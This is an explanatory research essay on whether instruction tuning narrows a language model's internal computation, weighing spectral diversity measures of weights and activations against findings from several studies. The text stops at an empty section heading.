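# Does instruction tuning reduce the diversity of a language model's internal computation?

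## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually build one in two steps. First, pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may produce four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Second, instruction tuning trains the model further, on smaller and more carefully selected data, to carry out requests. A base model and the tuned model made from it form a matched pair, and comparing them is the natural way to find out what the tuning did.

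People who work with tuned models have long noticed that these models give less varied answers, which *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* calls a well-known anecdotal observation. A further worry is that tuning may also make the network's internal computation less varied, and that this may reduce capability or robustness. Whether to expect this depends partly on what the tuning optimises.

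### The training stages

"Instruction tuning" sometimes means only supervised fine-tuning, as in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), and sometimes means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The wider sense suits the question better because people use the finished assistant. One common training sequence has three stages, and *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes their objectives.

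Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses that developers have collected and paired with instructions. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each response, using the same next-token loss as pretraining but on different data.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on comparisons. Each example holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and training minimises the average of

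$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy (usually the SFT model), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift in probability is enough to lower the loss, so the model stays close to the reference.

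Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers it writes itself. A program checks each answer, for instance by comparing a final number or running unit tests on code, and training maximises the expected reward. Any answer that passes earns the same reward, so a model with one reliable method scores as high as a model with ten. This is a reason to expect a loss of diversity at this stage in particular.

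### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Wu and colleagues describe each block as a self-attention module and a feed-forward network. The attention module has several attention heads that work in parallel. In each head, two weight matrices (query and key) determine an attention pattern, a table of how much each token draws on each other token. Two more (value and output) determine what information passes between tokens. The feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

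Each module adds its output to the token's vector. Researchers call this running sum, which passes from the first block to the last, the residual stream. After the last block, the model scores each possible next token by comparing the final vector with a stored vector for that token.

A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices, and once training ends they are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the weights produce for a particular text, including the residual stream. Because activations depend on the text, any claim about them should specify which text was used. For example, *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma-2-9B with its tuned version and found that their activations had similar structure on web pages but differed in the late layers on instructions.

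A model's weights and activations both form matrices. Every matrix has a spectrum, a list of values that give its magnitude along each of its independent directions. Spectral diversity is how evenly the total magnitude is spread across those directions. It is low when a few directions account for nearly all of the total.

### Regularisation and its direction

Regularisation is any pressure that restricts which solutions training can reach. Explicit regularisation is a penalty that developers add to the loss, with a coefficient that sets its strength. Weight decay penalises large weights. Weight consolidation penalises the squared distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, the standard penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have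 moved from those of a reference model. DPO builds in the same restraint through the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the coefficient $\beta$.

The implicit kind needs no extra term. Training on narrow data rewards only the abilities those data use, and the gradients neither target the pretrained network's other abilities nor maintain them. Such data can leave traces in the weights. In *Benchmark Shadows* (2026), training on data that broadened coverage gave spectra whose shape changed smoothly from layer to layer, while concentrated data gave an uneven profile, most visibly in the value matrices of attention. The differences were much weaker in the feed-forward layers.

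The phrase "regularising a model toward instruction following" conflates two pressures that act in different directions. The objective and the data push the model toward following instructions, while the usual explicit penalty, a KL term, pulls it back toward a reference model. In the first stage the reference is the base model, and in later stages it is a checkpoint that SFT has already changed. If the penalty were infinitely strong, the tuned model would equal its reference and lose no further diversity. So if tuning does narrow a model's computation, the objective and the data must cause it, and the KL penalty works against it.

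Experiments on older models support this. In *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT-large, a model that predicts masked words, on 13 classification tasks, with and without penalties that tie its activations to the pretrained ones. They measured diversity by the geometric mean of the five largest eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between activations. This index averaged 396 after ordinary fine-tuning and 584 with the strictest penalty. The index also rises when activations grow in size, so the gap may not be due to spread alone. But in the example they plotted, the eigenvalues were also more unequal after ordinary fine-tuning.

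*Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization* (2024) found that dropout, weight decay and more varied training data had similar effects on weight spectra, including smaller weights and higher spectral entropy, meaning a more even spread. This suggests that varied data acts as a regulariser, and that using narrow data looks more like removing one. "Regularisation" is therefore a poor name for whatever might reduce diversity.

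### The argument in four premises

Stated with its steps apart, the argument runs:

1. Instruction tuning restricts a model's internal degrees of freedom, the independent directions in weights or activations along which its computation can vary.
2. The restriction shows as lower spectral diversity than in the base model.
3. Lower spectral diversity means less varied computation.
4. Less varied computation costs capability or robustness.

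The conclusion that instruction tuning harms capability or robustness by reducing internal diversity depends on all four premises. If one of them is false, tuning might still do harm through some other mechanism, but spectra would be the wrong thing to measure to find it.

Ordinary tuning leaves every matrix the same size, so Premise 1 must mean that the tuned model uses fewer directions, not that it has fewer parameters. The main rival is the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which tuning mostly teaches a model to select among formats and styles that the base model already has. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) builds on this idea and hypothesises that base models already contain narrow distributions of continuations, and that tuning steers them there through stylistic openers such as "Sure". A small change in the first few tokens could then make answers much less varied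 while the model's internal computation stays nearly the same.

A real internal change may not show up in the spectrum, though premise 2 requires it to. Wu and colleagues describe the change in feed-forward networks as a slight rotation of the pretrained basis toward tasks such as writing and coding. A pure rotation changes which directions a matrix uses but not its singular values, so a model could specialise considerably in this way without losing any spectral diversity.

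Premise 3 looks the least secure for weights, because very different matrices can compute the same function. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses spectra to trace which model descends from which, lists several such equivalences: rescaling, reordering hidden units, and reparameterising chains of linear maps. The first two do little harm. Reordering leaves the singular values alone, and a common scale factor drops out when one normalises the spectrum. Linear chains are more troublesome. In an attention head the value matrix $W_v$ and the output matrix $W_o$ act in succession with nothing nonlinear between them, so only their product matters. For any invertible matrix $M$,

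$$W_v W_o = (W_v M)(M^{-1} W_o),$$

and a suitable $M$ can make the spectrum of $W_v M$ as even or as lopsided as one likes while the head computes exactly what it did before. The two halves of a matched pair share a starting point, and tuning probably does not wander far along such equivalences, so the problem is milder here than between unrelated models. Still, the step from spectrum to computation needs an argument of its own.

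As for premise 4, the capability a model loses when it is trained to be helpful, safe or obedient is called the alignment tax, but lost diversity need not be its cause. Compression may even help. Li and colleagues report that during pretraining, downstream performance improved markedly in a phase when the effective rank (roughly, the number of directions in real use) was falling. The experiments of Razdaibiedina and colleagues also suggest that activations can hold more useful information without having a more even spectrum, though the paper does not draw this out. Their looser penalty, which requires only that a small network be able to rebuild the pretrained activations from the new ones, gave no more diversity than ordinary fine-tuning once they counted ten eigenvalues (91 against 92) or twenty (13 against 14). Yet it had the best average accuracy of all the methods. It also kept the activations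 more useful for other tasks. When the researchers froze the tuned network and trained only a new linear classifier on top, the average score was 47.1, against 39.4 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Two opposite meanings of "uniform"

People sometimes worry that tuning makes a model's internal structure more uniform, but "more uniform" can mean either less diverse or more diverse. For a spectrum it means more diverse, and both Razdaibiedina and colleagues and Li and colleagues use the word this way. For example, if each of a matrix's four directions carries a quarter of the total, the spectrum is perfectly even and the effective rank is 4, the maximum. If one direction carries 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

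When layers or heads are uniform in the sense that they all do much the same thing, the network is less diverse. *DiverseDiT++* (2026), a study of transformers that generate images, measures this kind of diversity as dissimilarity between blocks and finds that it grows during training. Diversity between layers is also independent of how even each layer's spectrum is, so every layer could have a perfectly even spectrum and still be a copy of its neighbour.

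The word "uniform" can have different meanings within a single paper. In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël (2026) calls the Llama models uniform because they process ten languages in much the same way, and counts this as a strength. Elsewhere, "uniform attention" means a degenerate state in which a head spreads its weight equally over all tokens. It is safer to call a spectrum "even" and layers, heads or languages "homogeneous", and to say each time what was measured.

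### Who comes near the claim

No paper seems to argue for all four premises, but several make part of the argument. Noël finds lower average algebraic connectivity (a measure of how well connected the graph of attention between tokens is) in tuned models than in base models, and asks whether the behavioural gains of alignment outweigh a possible increase in brittleness. Li and colleagues link each training stage to a change in effective rank, which rises under SFT and DPO but falls under RLVR. This difference complicates any claim about instruction tuning as a whole.

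*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the part of the residual stream closest to the prediction shrank to fewer directions in 7 of 8 matched pairs. The paper interprets this as an improvement because the tuned models also responded more consistently to paraphrases of the same prompt. The case studies in *Model Medicine* (2026) give more reason for concern. When the base model had no circuit for recalling a fact, tuning created one that was concentrated and fragile. Tuning strengthened weak circuits and left strong ones largely unchanged. On this account, the harm depends on the base model and is not a general effect of tuning.

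Murthy, Ullman and Hu's *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) uses the phrase "internal diversity". It describes alignment's effect on this diversity as debated and suggests a trade-off between value alignment and conceptual diversity. It measures diversity only through models' answers, such as which colour a simulated person associates with a word. Most of its comparisons are between a model with preference training and one that already had instruction fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about how either differs from the base model.

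The earliest explicit statement of the core idea appears to be in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020), which predates the current kind of assistant. In it, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning collapses the wide range of information in a model's representations into "a smaller set needed only for the immediate task". They tuned RoBERTa, another model that predicts masked words, to classify the sentiment of sentences, froze it, and trained a linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse on these tasks than their own method, which penalises the model when a little random noise in the input changes its output. When they fine-tuned on three further tasks in sequence, the ordinary model's representations also became less useful for the original task. These results support a version of premises 1 and 4 without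 relying on spectra, though here the researchers proposed regularisation as the cure. They also trained the model on one narrow task at a time, whereas an assistant is trained on many kinds of request, so how much of the 2020 result carries over is an open question.

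## How to measure the diversity of internal computation

Premises 2 and 3 are about spectra. To test them, a researcher has to choose a matrix and a formula that reduces its spectrum to one number. Papers use several combinations of matrix and formula, and some of these have the same name.

### Singular values and eigenvalues

A matrix turns one vector into another. If it acts on every vector of length 1, the results form an ellipsoid whose half-axis lengths are the matrix's singular values. A singular value of 5 means the matrix makes vectors along one direction five times as long, while a singular value of 0 means it maps vectors along a direction to zero.

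Only square matrices have eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The matrices used here are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, so each eigenvalue can represent how much of a quantity lies along its eigenvector.

With activations, that amount is variance. Suppose a researcher runs a model on $M$ texts and records a vector of $d$ activations for each. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $F$. The researcher subtracts the average row from every row, then computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma = F^\top F/M$, whose eigenvalues are the variances of the activations along $d$ perpendicular directions. If the centered $F$ has singular values $s_i$, these eigenvalues are $s_i^2/M$. Some papers start from the $s_i$ and others from their squares, so their results differ even on the same activations.

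Subtracting the average also matters because, if all the vectors share a large common part, the uncentred spectrum is dominated by one direction that doesn't reflect how the model responds to different texts. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) defines both centred and uncentred versions and studies the centred one.

### Effective rank, participation ratio and the decay exponent

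The effective rank divides each value in a spectrum by the total, so that the shares $p_i$ sum to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The result is $n$ when $n$ directions have equal shares, and 1 when a single direction has the whole share. Li and colleagues apply this formula to the covariance of last-layer activations at the final token of each text, and call the result RankMe.

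The participation ratio is a similar soft count:

$$\text{participation ratio}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

It too gives $n$ for $n$ equal values and 1 for a single value, but it gives less weight to small shares. Chun and colleagues apply it to activations and cite earlier work in which, when the measure was $k$, the top $k$ directions typically held 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. An unfinished blog post, *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, applies it to weights, using the product of a head's query and key matrices. Using the product avoids the kind of ambiguity described earlier for the value and output matrices.

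If a matrix has eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of these shares is 1.28, so the effective rank is $e^{1.28}=3.60$. The participation ratio is $10^2/(16+9+4+1)=3.33$. A less even spectrum with the same total, such as 7, 1, 1 and 1, has a lower effective rank and participation ratio.

| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank from square roots |
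|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.60 | 3.33 | 3.88 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 3.58 |

Multiplying every eigenvalue by a constant changes none of these numbers, so they avoid the weakness of the geometric mean that Razdaibiedina and colleagues used. For the same reason, neither index can detect when all of a model's activations have shrunk by the same factor.

The last column gives the scores computed from singular values instead of eigenvalues. Singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues, and taking square roots makes the spectrum look more even. The lopsided spectrum scores 3.58 with singular values, while the more even one scores 3.60 with eigenvalues. A reader who compared these two scores across papers would wrongly conclude that the two matrices were about equally diverse.

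This problem affects RankMe. The name comes from *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), a study of image models that used the singular values of the matrix of representations. Li and colleagues use covariance eigenvalues instead, and no fixed factor converts one version into the other. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) defines both. In its simplified model of attention in text generators, the version with squared singular values grows with the logarithm of the text's length, while the unsquared version grows at least as fast as the cube of that logarithm. The paper also uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The stable rank would be 2.5 for the first spectrum in the table and 1.43 for the second.

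"Participation ratio" also has two meanings. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses the term for the exponential of the entropy of squared singular values, which is the effective rank. The first spectrum has a participation ratio of 3.60 by Xu's formula and 3.33 by the usual one.

Effective rank and participation ratio can rank two spectra in opposite orders. Suppose that in the first spectrum one direction holds half the variance and fifty others hold 1 per cent each. Its effective rank is 14.1 and its participation ratio is 3.9. A second spectrum with five equal directions scores 5 on both, so it is less diverse than the first by effective rank but more diverse by participation ratio. This case is plausible because Li and colleagues report that the activations of language models have heavy-tailed spectra, with a few large values and many small ones. In GPT-2's query-key matrices, however,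 the two indices moved together closely, according to the blog post.

The power-law decay exponent describes the shape of the whole curve. It is the $\alpha$ that best fits

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th largest eigenvalue. With $\alpha=1$ the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with $\alpha=2$ it is a hundredth. A larger exponent therefore means lower diversity. For a perfect power law over 1,000 directions, the effective rank is about 180 when $\alpha=1$ and about 5 when $\alpha=2$. Li and colleagues compute the exponent from the same covariance matrix as RankMe and point out that, unlike RankMe, it does not depend on the width of the network. A network with 4,000 directions and $\alpha=1$ would have an effective rank of about 425, though its spectrum falls off in the same way.

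The exponent came into use through vision models. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) found power-law spectra in the intermediate layers of several architectures, and better performance on later tasks when $\alpha$ was closer to 1, so the best value was an intermediate one rather than the one for the most even spectrum. However, $\alpha$ means little when the spectrum does not follow a power law. Garrido and colleagues note that this happens when representations have collapsed onto a few directions, and people fear that tuning might cause such a collapse. RankMe does not assume a power law, as *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) points out, so it is the safer of the two for this purpose.

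### Algebraic connectivity and the spectral entropy of attention

One can take the singular values of an attention pattern directly, as Li and Yao do. Noël instead turns each layer's attention into a graph whose nodes are the tokens of a text. If $A_h$ is the attention pattern of head $h$, the strengths of the connections are

$$W=\sum_h \alpha_h\,\tfrac12\big(A_h+A_h^\top\big),$$

where the weight $\alpha_h$ is proportional to the total attention in head $h$. Averaging each pattern with its transpose discards the direction of attention, so the graph registers that two tokens are connected but not which one draws on the other. The graph's Laplacian is $L=D-W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each token's total connection strength.

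The smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian is always 0. The second-smallest, $\lambda_2$, is the algebraic connectivity. It is 0 exactly when the graph falls into separate parts, and it is low when only weak connections hold the parts together. The spectral entropy uses all the eigenvalues:

$$H=-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log_2\hat\lambda_i,\qquad \hat\lambda_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

$H$ is the entropy used to compute the effective rank, with the logarithm in base 2, so $2^H$ is the effective rank of the Laplacian. *The von Neumann entropy of networks* (2008) defines the same quantity for graphs. Multiplying all the connections by a constant leaves $H$ unchanged but multiplies $\lambda_2$ by the same constant. The connectivity $\lambda_2$ therefore falls when tokens simply attend more to themselves, since a token's attention to itself cancels out of $L$ and leaves less attention for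 other tokens.

Consider one head, four tokens and no causal mask (the rule that prevents a token from attending to later ones). If every token attends equally to all four, each entry of $A$ is 1/4, the Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 1, and connectivity is 1. The spectral entropy is $\log_2 3=1.58$, the highest value possible for four tokens. *The laplacian of a graph as a density matrix* proves that the maximum for $n$ nodes is $\log_2(n-1)$. The head reaches this maximum even though it favors no token and gives every token the same average of all four.

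If the tokens instead form two isolated pairs, and each token divides its attention equally between itself and its partner, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so connectivity is 0 and the entropy is 1. This head at least distinguishes a token's partner from the other tokens, which could be useful if the pairs were, say, adjectives and their nouns. High connectivity therefore doesn't necessarily mean rich computation.

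Models that generate text use a causal mask, so the table below adds two masked patterns. The last column gives the effective rank of the attention pattern itself, computed from its squared singular values.

| Attention among four tokens | Connectivity | Spectral entropy | Effective rank of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, equal attention | 1 | 1.58 | 1 |
| No mask, two isolated pairs | 0 | 1.00 | 2 |
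| Causal mask, equal attention to all visible tokens | 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.0 |
| Causal mask, all attention on the first token | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

Equal attention without a mask has the highest possible spectral entropy and the lowest possible effective rank. Both are spectral measures of the same head, and they rank it at opposite ends. Under a causal mask, connectivity is also the same for a head that averages everything it can see and for one that looks only at the first token. The mask itself adds diversity by one measure: as Li and Yao show, equal attention has rank one without it, but keeps a tail of smaller singular values with it, because each token then averages a different stretch of text. (From plain singular values, the 2.0 in the third row would be 3.1.)

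Noël recognizes the first problem and proposes reading the two indices together, treating high connectivity with low entropy as structured and high connectivity with high entropy as degenerate. But in the same paper, Noël also interprets high entropy as a sign of distributed processing, so a change in entropy could count as an improvement or a deterioration, depending on which interpretation one applies.

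Connectivity values are also hard to compare between papers. Under a causal mask, no other token attends to the last one, and averaging the pattern with its transpose halves the weights of that token's connections. If the head weights sum to 1, this limits connectivity to at most $n/(2(n-1))$ for $n$ tokens, or roughly 0.5 for an ordinary sentence. Noël reports about 0.80 for the Llama models on English, so he probably scaled the weights or the Laplacian differently from the printed formula.

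Spectral entropy also depends on such choices. In a star graph, every token connects only to the first. Some researchers rescale each connection by the total strengths of the two nodes it joins, which raises the entropy of a four-token star from 1.25 to 1.5. *Symmetric Laplacians, Quantum Density Matrices and their Von-Neumann Entropy* (2017) found that large stars come close to the maximum entropy under its convention, although earlier work had conjectured that the star has the lowest. *Note on von Neumann and Rényi entropies of a Graph* (2016) shows that adding a link to a graph can lower its entropy.

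### Whether a spectrum measures variety of computation

Premise 3 is that lower spectral diversity means less varied computation. The attention examples are evidence against it for connectivity and spectral entropy. The indices for weights and activations are easier to interpret, but they also have limits.

Singular values ignore rotation. A matrix that doubles only the first of its two inputs has the same singular values, 2 and 1, as one that doubles only the second. Li and Yao deliberately discard this directional information. They take the table of raw scores from which a head computes its attention and keep only its singular values. In the resulting model, each token either attends mainly to itself or averages over all tokens, regardless of what the original head did.

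A more serious problem with activation spectra is that they measure variance, which is a poor guide to what a network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, where both features served the same purpose, the easy one accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. If this network lost the ability to report the hard feature, it would lose half of what it could do, but its spectrum might hardly change.

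*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), an earlier paper by Lampinen and colleagues, distinguishes a feature's computational role from its share of variance. The computational role is the feature's contribution to the output once the network has computed it. The share of variance is how well a linear regression from the feature predicts the activations. The experiments traced part of the gap between the two to the order of learning. Features that the network learned first took up more variance, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Instruction tuning comes last in a model's training, so if the same bias holds there, abilities acquired during tuning may occupy little variance even when the model relies on them heavily. This extrapolates from small networks, though Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases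 in transformers.

The same experiments show that networks with similar activations can compute different functions. A network trained on both features had activations very similar to those of a network trained only on the easy feature, and very different from those of a network trained only on the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as the extreme case. It computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the intermediate numbers look patternless even though the system is computing an ordinary function.

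Li and colleagues removed the 10 directions of highest variance from the activations of OLMo-2-7B, and its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 0.970 to 0.966. When they kept only those 10 directions, accuracy fell to 0.155. Keeping the top 50 gave 0.308, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Five other models showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to use indices that cover the whole spectrum, such as RankMe, rather than the top few directions. That seems right, but RankMe still weights each direction by its variance. The experiment suggests that variance is the wrong weight, since removing the directions that contribute most to the index reduced accuracy far less than removing the rest.

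A network that has learned very little can also score high on spectral diversity, because an untrained network's matrices are random and random matrices have fairly even spectra. Xu measured the effective rank of each attention head's output during the training of the Pythia models. Heads in the first layer started at about 60, because they initially spread their attention over all positions, and ended between 2 and 30. The blog post found that most heads in GPT-2 have query-key matrices whose participation ratio is close to that of random matrices, and that the ratios are systematically lower in larger models. The spectrum plausibly narrows as a network comes to favour some directions over others, which can accompany either a gain or a loss of abilities. This explanation is more plausible than equating lower spectral diversity with less varied computation, which would imply that training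 makes a network's computation less varied and that larger models are more limited.

The indices are still useful. If a tuned model's activations on fixed prompts span fewer directions than the base model's, the model has changed internally, and a large enough reduction must lose information. In the extreme case, a network whose activations are the same for every prompt cannot give different answers. Premise 3 is safe to assume near that extreme, but it needs separate support for the moderate differences that a matched pair is likely to show.

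### Dependence on the prompts

An index computed from activations describes the model on the chosen prompts and not the model in general. If all the prompts are alike, even a very flexible model will show few directions. The number of prompts matters too. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate law for the participation ratio that one measures by simply applying the formula to a sample:

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1{\text{true}},$$

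where $P$ is the number of prompts and $Q$ the number of neurons recorded. In a language model one can record every neuron, so the $1/Q$ term drops out and only the prompts are a sample. If the true value is 100, then 48 prompts give about 32, 483 prompts give about 83, and 10,000 give about 99.

Using the same prompts for both models does not remove the problem, because small samples shrink the measured difference between models. A second model with a true value of 200, twice that of the first, would score about 39 on the same 48 prompts. That is only about a fifth higher than the first model's score, and a researcher might dismiss the difference as noise.

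Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the terms that pair a prompt with itself. They tested the correction on the base version of Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages and the vector at each sentence's last token. The corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as they reduced the number of sentences. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low, but it still generally rose toward the middle layers and fell after them. Comparisons between layers of one model are therefore less sensitive to the number of sentences than the absolute values are. In studies that use RankMe, Garrido and colleagues took 25,600 samples, and Li and colleagues say they need about 10,000.

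Noise can distort a comparison in the other direction, by making the spectrum look more even than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) studies the average vector for each token across many contexts. Averaging over a limited number of contexts leaves an error that adds roughly equal variance in every direction. The error is larger when a token's vector changes more with context, and the amount of change varied by a factor of 700 between the networks in the study. Better models tend to have more of this variation, so the bias is largest for the models that researchers might most readily believe are diverse. The paper corrects for the error by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the index from what the halves have in common. A tuned model's vectors could also change with context more or less than its base model's, and then the bias would differ between the two measurements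 even if the prompts were identical.

### Counting functions instead

A more direct way to measure the diversity of computation is to count the different functions that a network's parts perform. Xu does this for attention heads, using six classes. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B, which helps the model predict B. Heads in the other five classes attend to the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the first token of the text, the current token itself, or nearby tokens. Xu assigns a head to a class if it attends to the relevant positions at least 30 times as much as it would if it attended to all positions equally.

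A head can attend to the right position without the model using its output, so Xu then switches off the candidate heads and compares the effect with that of switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers. In a small model trained to retrieve a code word from a text, the task depended on four heads. Switching them off reduced accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while switching off four random heads in the same layers made no difference. Across the models in the study, the circuits (groups of heads that jointly perform a task) contained 3 to 11 heads.

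Xu also tested how much can be learned from a spectrum alone. The effective rank of a head's output, accumulated over training, helped to identify heads whose output depended on the content of the text. In the small model, it was enough to identify the code-word heads without any information about the task. In models with about a billion parameters, it mostly ranked general-purpose heads in the first layers above the heads that performed the task. Effective rank alone also could not distinguish an induction head from a previous-token head, so two networks could have similar effective ranks even if one contained six kinds of head and the other only one.

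Counts miss any function that no one has thought to look for, and they depend on the thresholds used. In the larger models, at least 70 per cent of heads fell into the first-token class, which hid other functions that some of them also had. When Xu instead counted heads whose induction-like attention exceeded chance, the share ranged from 4.7 to 27.3 per cent across three models with about a billion active parameters, and it varied with how common first-token attention was, not with model size. Xu also trained the small model six times from different random starting points, and different heads performed the code-word task each time. This variation should be less of a problem for a matched pair, since tuning starts from the base model's own heads. Switching off the same heads in both models can test whether they still perform the same function.

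## What instruction tuning does to the weight matrices

Weights are the simplest place to test premise 2, because their spectra do not depend on the choice of prompts. If instruction tuning concentrated a model's weights on fewer directions, the tuned matrices would have a lower effective rank than the base model's. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared the two sets of matrices directly. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as

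$$W=U\Sigma V^\top=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top .$$

A weight matrix maps each right singular vector $v_i$ to the direction of the left singular vector $u_i$ and multiplies its length by the singular value $\sigma_i$. Tuning can change the singular values, the singular vectors or both.

### Nearly one factor for a whole spectrum

He and Cao compared four base models with two tuned versions of each. One is the developer's own instruction-tuned model, and the other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained to imitate long worked solutions from a larger model. For each of the four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices in every layer, they divided the tuned matrix's largest singular value by the base matrix's largest, the second-largest by the second-largest, and so on.

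These ratios were almost constant from the start of the list to the end. If tuning had concentrated the weights on a few directions, the ratios would have started high and fallen. The table gives the average ratio for each kind of matrix, as a range where the kinds differ.

| Base model | Instruction-tuned, all seven kinds | Reasoning model, six kinds | Reasoning model, attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
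| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.902–0.908 | 0.951–0.972 | 1.355 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.902–0.910 | 0.974–0.985 | 1.380 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.995–0.998 | 0.990–1.004 | 1.411 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.986–0.994 | 1.395 |

The averages cover the largest 90 per cent of singular values in all layers. For the instruction-tuned models, the standard deviation around them was never above 0.011. The factor varies a great deal. Tuning shrank the singular values of the two mathematics models by about 10 per cent and those of Qwen2.5-14B by 0.1 per cent. In the reasoning models, the singular values of the attention output matrix grew by 36 to 41 per cent, while those of the other matrices hardly changed. Even in the attention output matrix, one factor fits nearly all the singular values.

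As a control, He and Cao compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining data. The average ratios ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, and the standard deviation in the query matrices was 0.17, about 37 times that of the instruction-tuned model. So sharing an architecture is not enough to give two models a constant ratio.

He and Cao found the same pattern in six further pairs, but they show these results only as heat maps, without numerical values. Three of the pairs isolate or include reinforcement learning. They class a fourth, Gemma-2-2B, as supervised, but describe its training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a small set of reasoning examples, and the pattern held after each of the five epochs.

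### What the common factor means for effective rank

He and Cao do not report effective ranks, but we can roughly estimate how tuning changes them. If tuning multiplied every singular value by the same factor $\alpha$, the effective rank would not change, because it depends only on each singular value's share $p_i$ of the total. The real factors vary slightly. If they are $\alpha(1+\varepsilon_i)$ with small $\varepsilon_i$, then to first order the effective rank changes by a fraction no larger than the standard deviation of $\varepsilon_i$ times that of $\ln p_i$, with both standard deviations weighted by $p_i$. In the query matrices of the tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the $\varepsilon_i$ have a standard deviation of about 0.5 per cent. Even if $\ln p_i$ had a standard deviation of 1, which is a wide spread, an effective rank of 1,000 would fall no lower than about 995.

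This leaves out the smallest tenth of the singular values, where He and Cao did see fluctuations. Those values contribute little to the effective rank. In a random square matrix they make up about 1 per cent of the sum of all singular values, and setting them to zero would lower the effective rank by only about 3 per cent. Trained matrices have different spectra, but a large fall in effective rank would still require a change in the other nine tenths, where He and Cao found almost none. So premise 2 fails for the weights of these models.

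Fine-tuning is not mathematically guaranteed to leave a matrix's spectrum nearly unchanged. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured effective rank before and after fine-tuning, though only in image classifiers. Most values barely changed; in one model, the effective rank of a feed-forward matrix went from 728.8 to 728.7. The exceptions were models pretrained on images with captions and then fine-tuned to classify images. In one of these, the effective rank of one feed-forward matrix fell from 954.5 to 922.8, and the effective rank of the next rose from 779.2 to 925.4. Fine-tuning can therefore reshape a spectrum, perhaps when the new task is far from pretraining, but the largest changes they found were increases in effective rank.

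### Matching rotations

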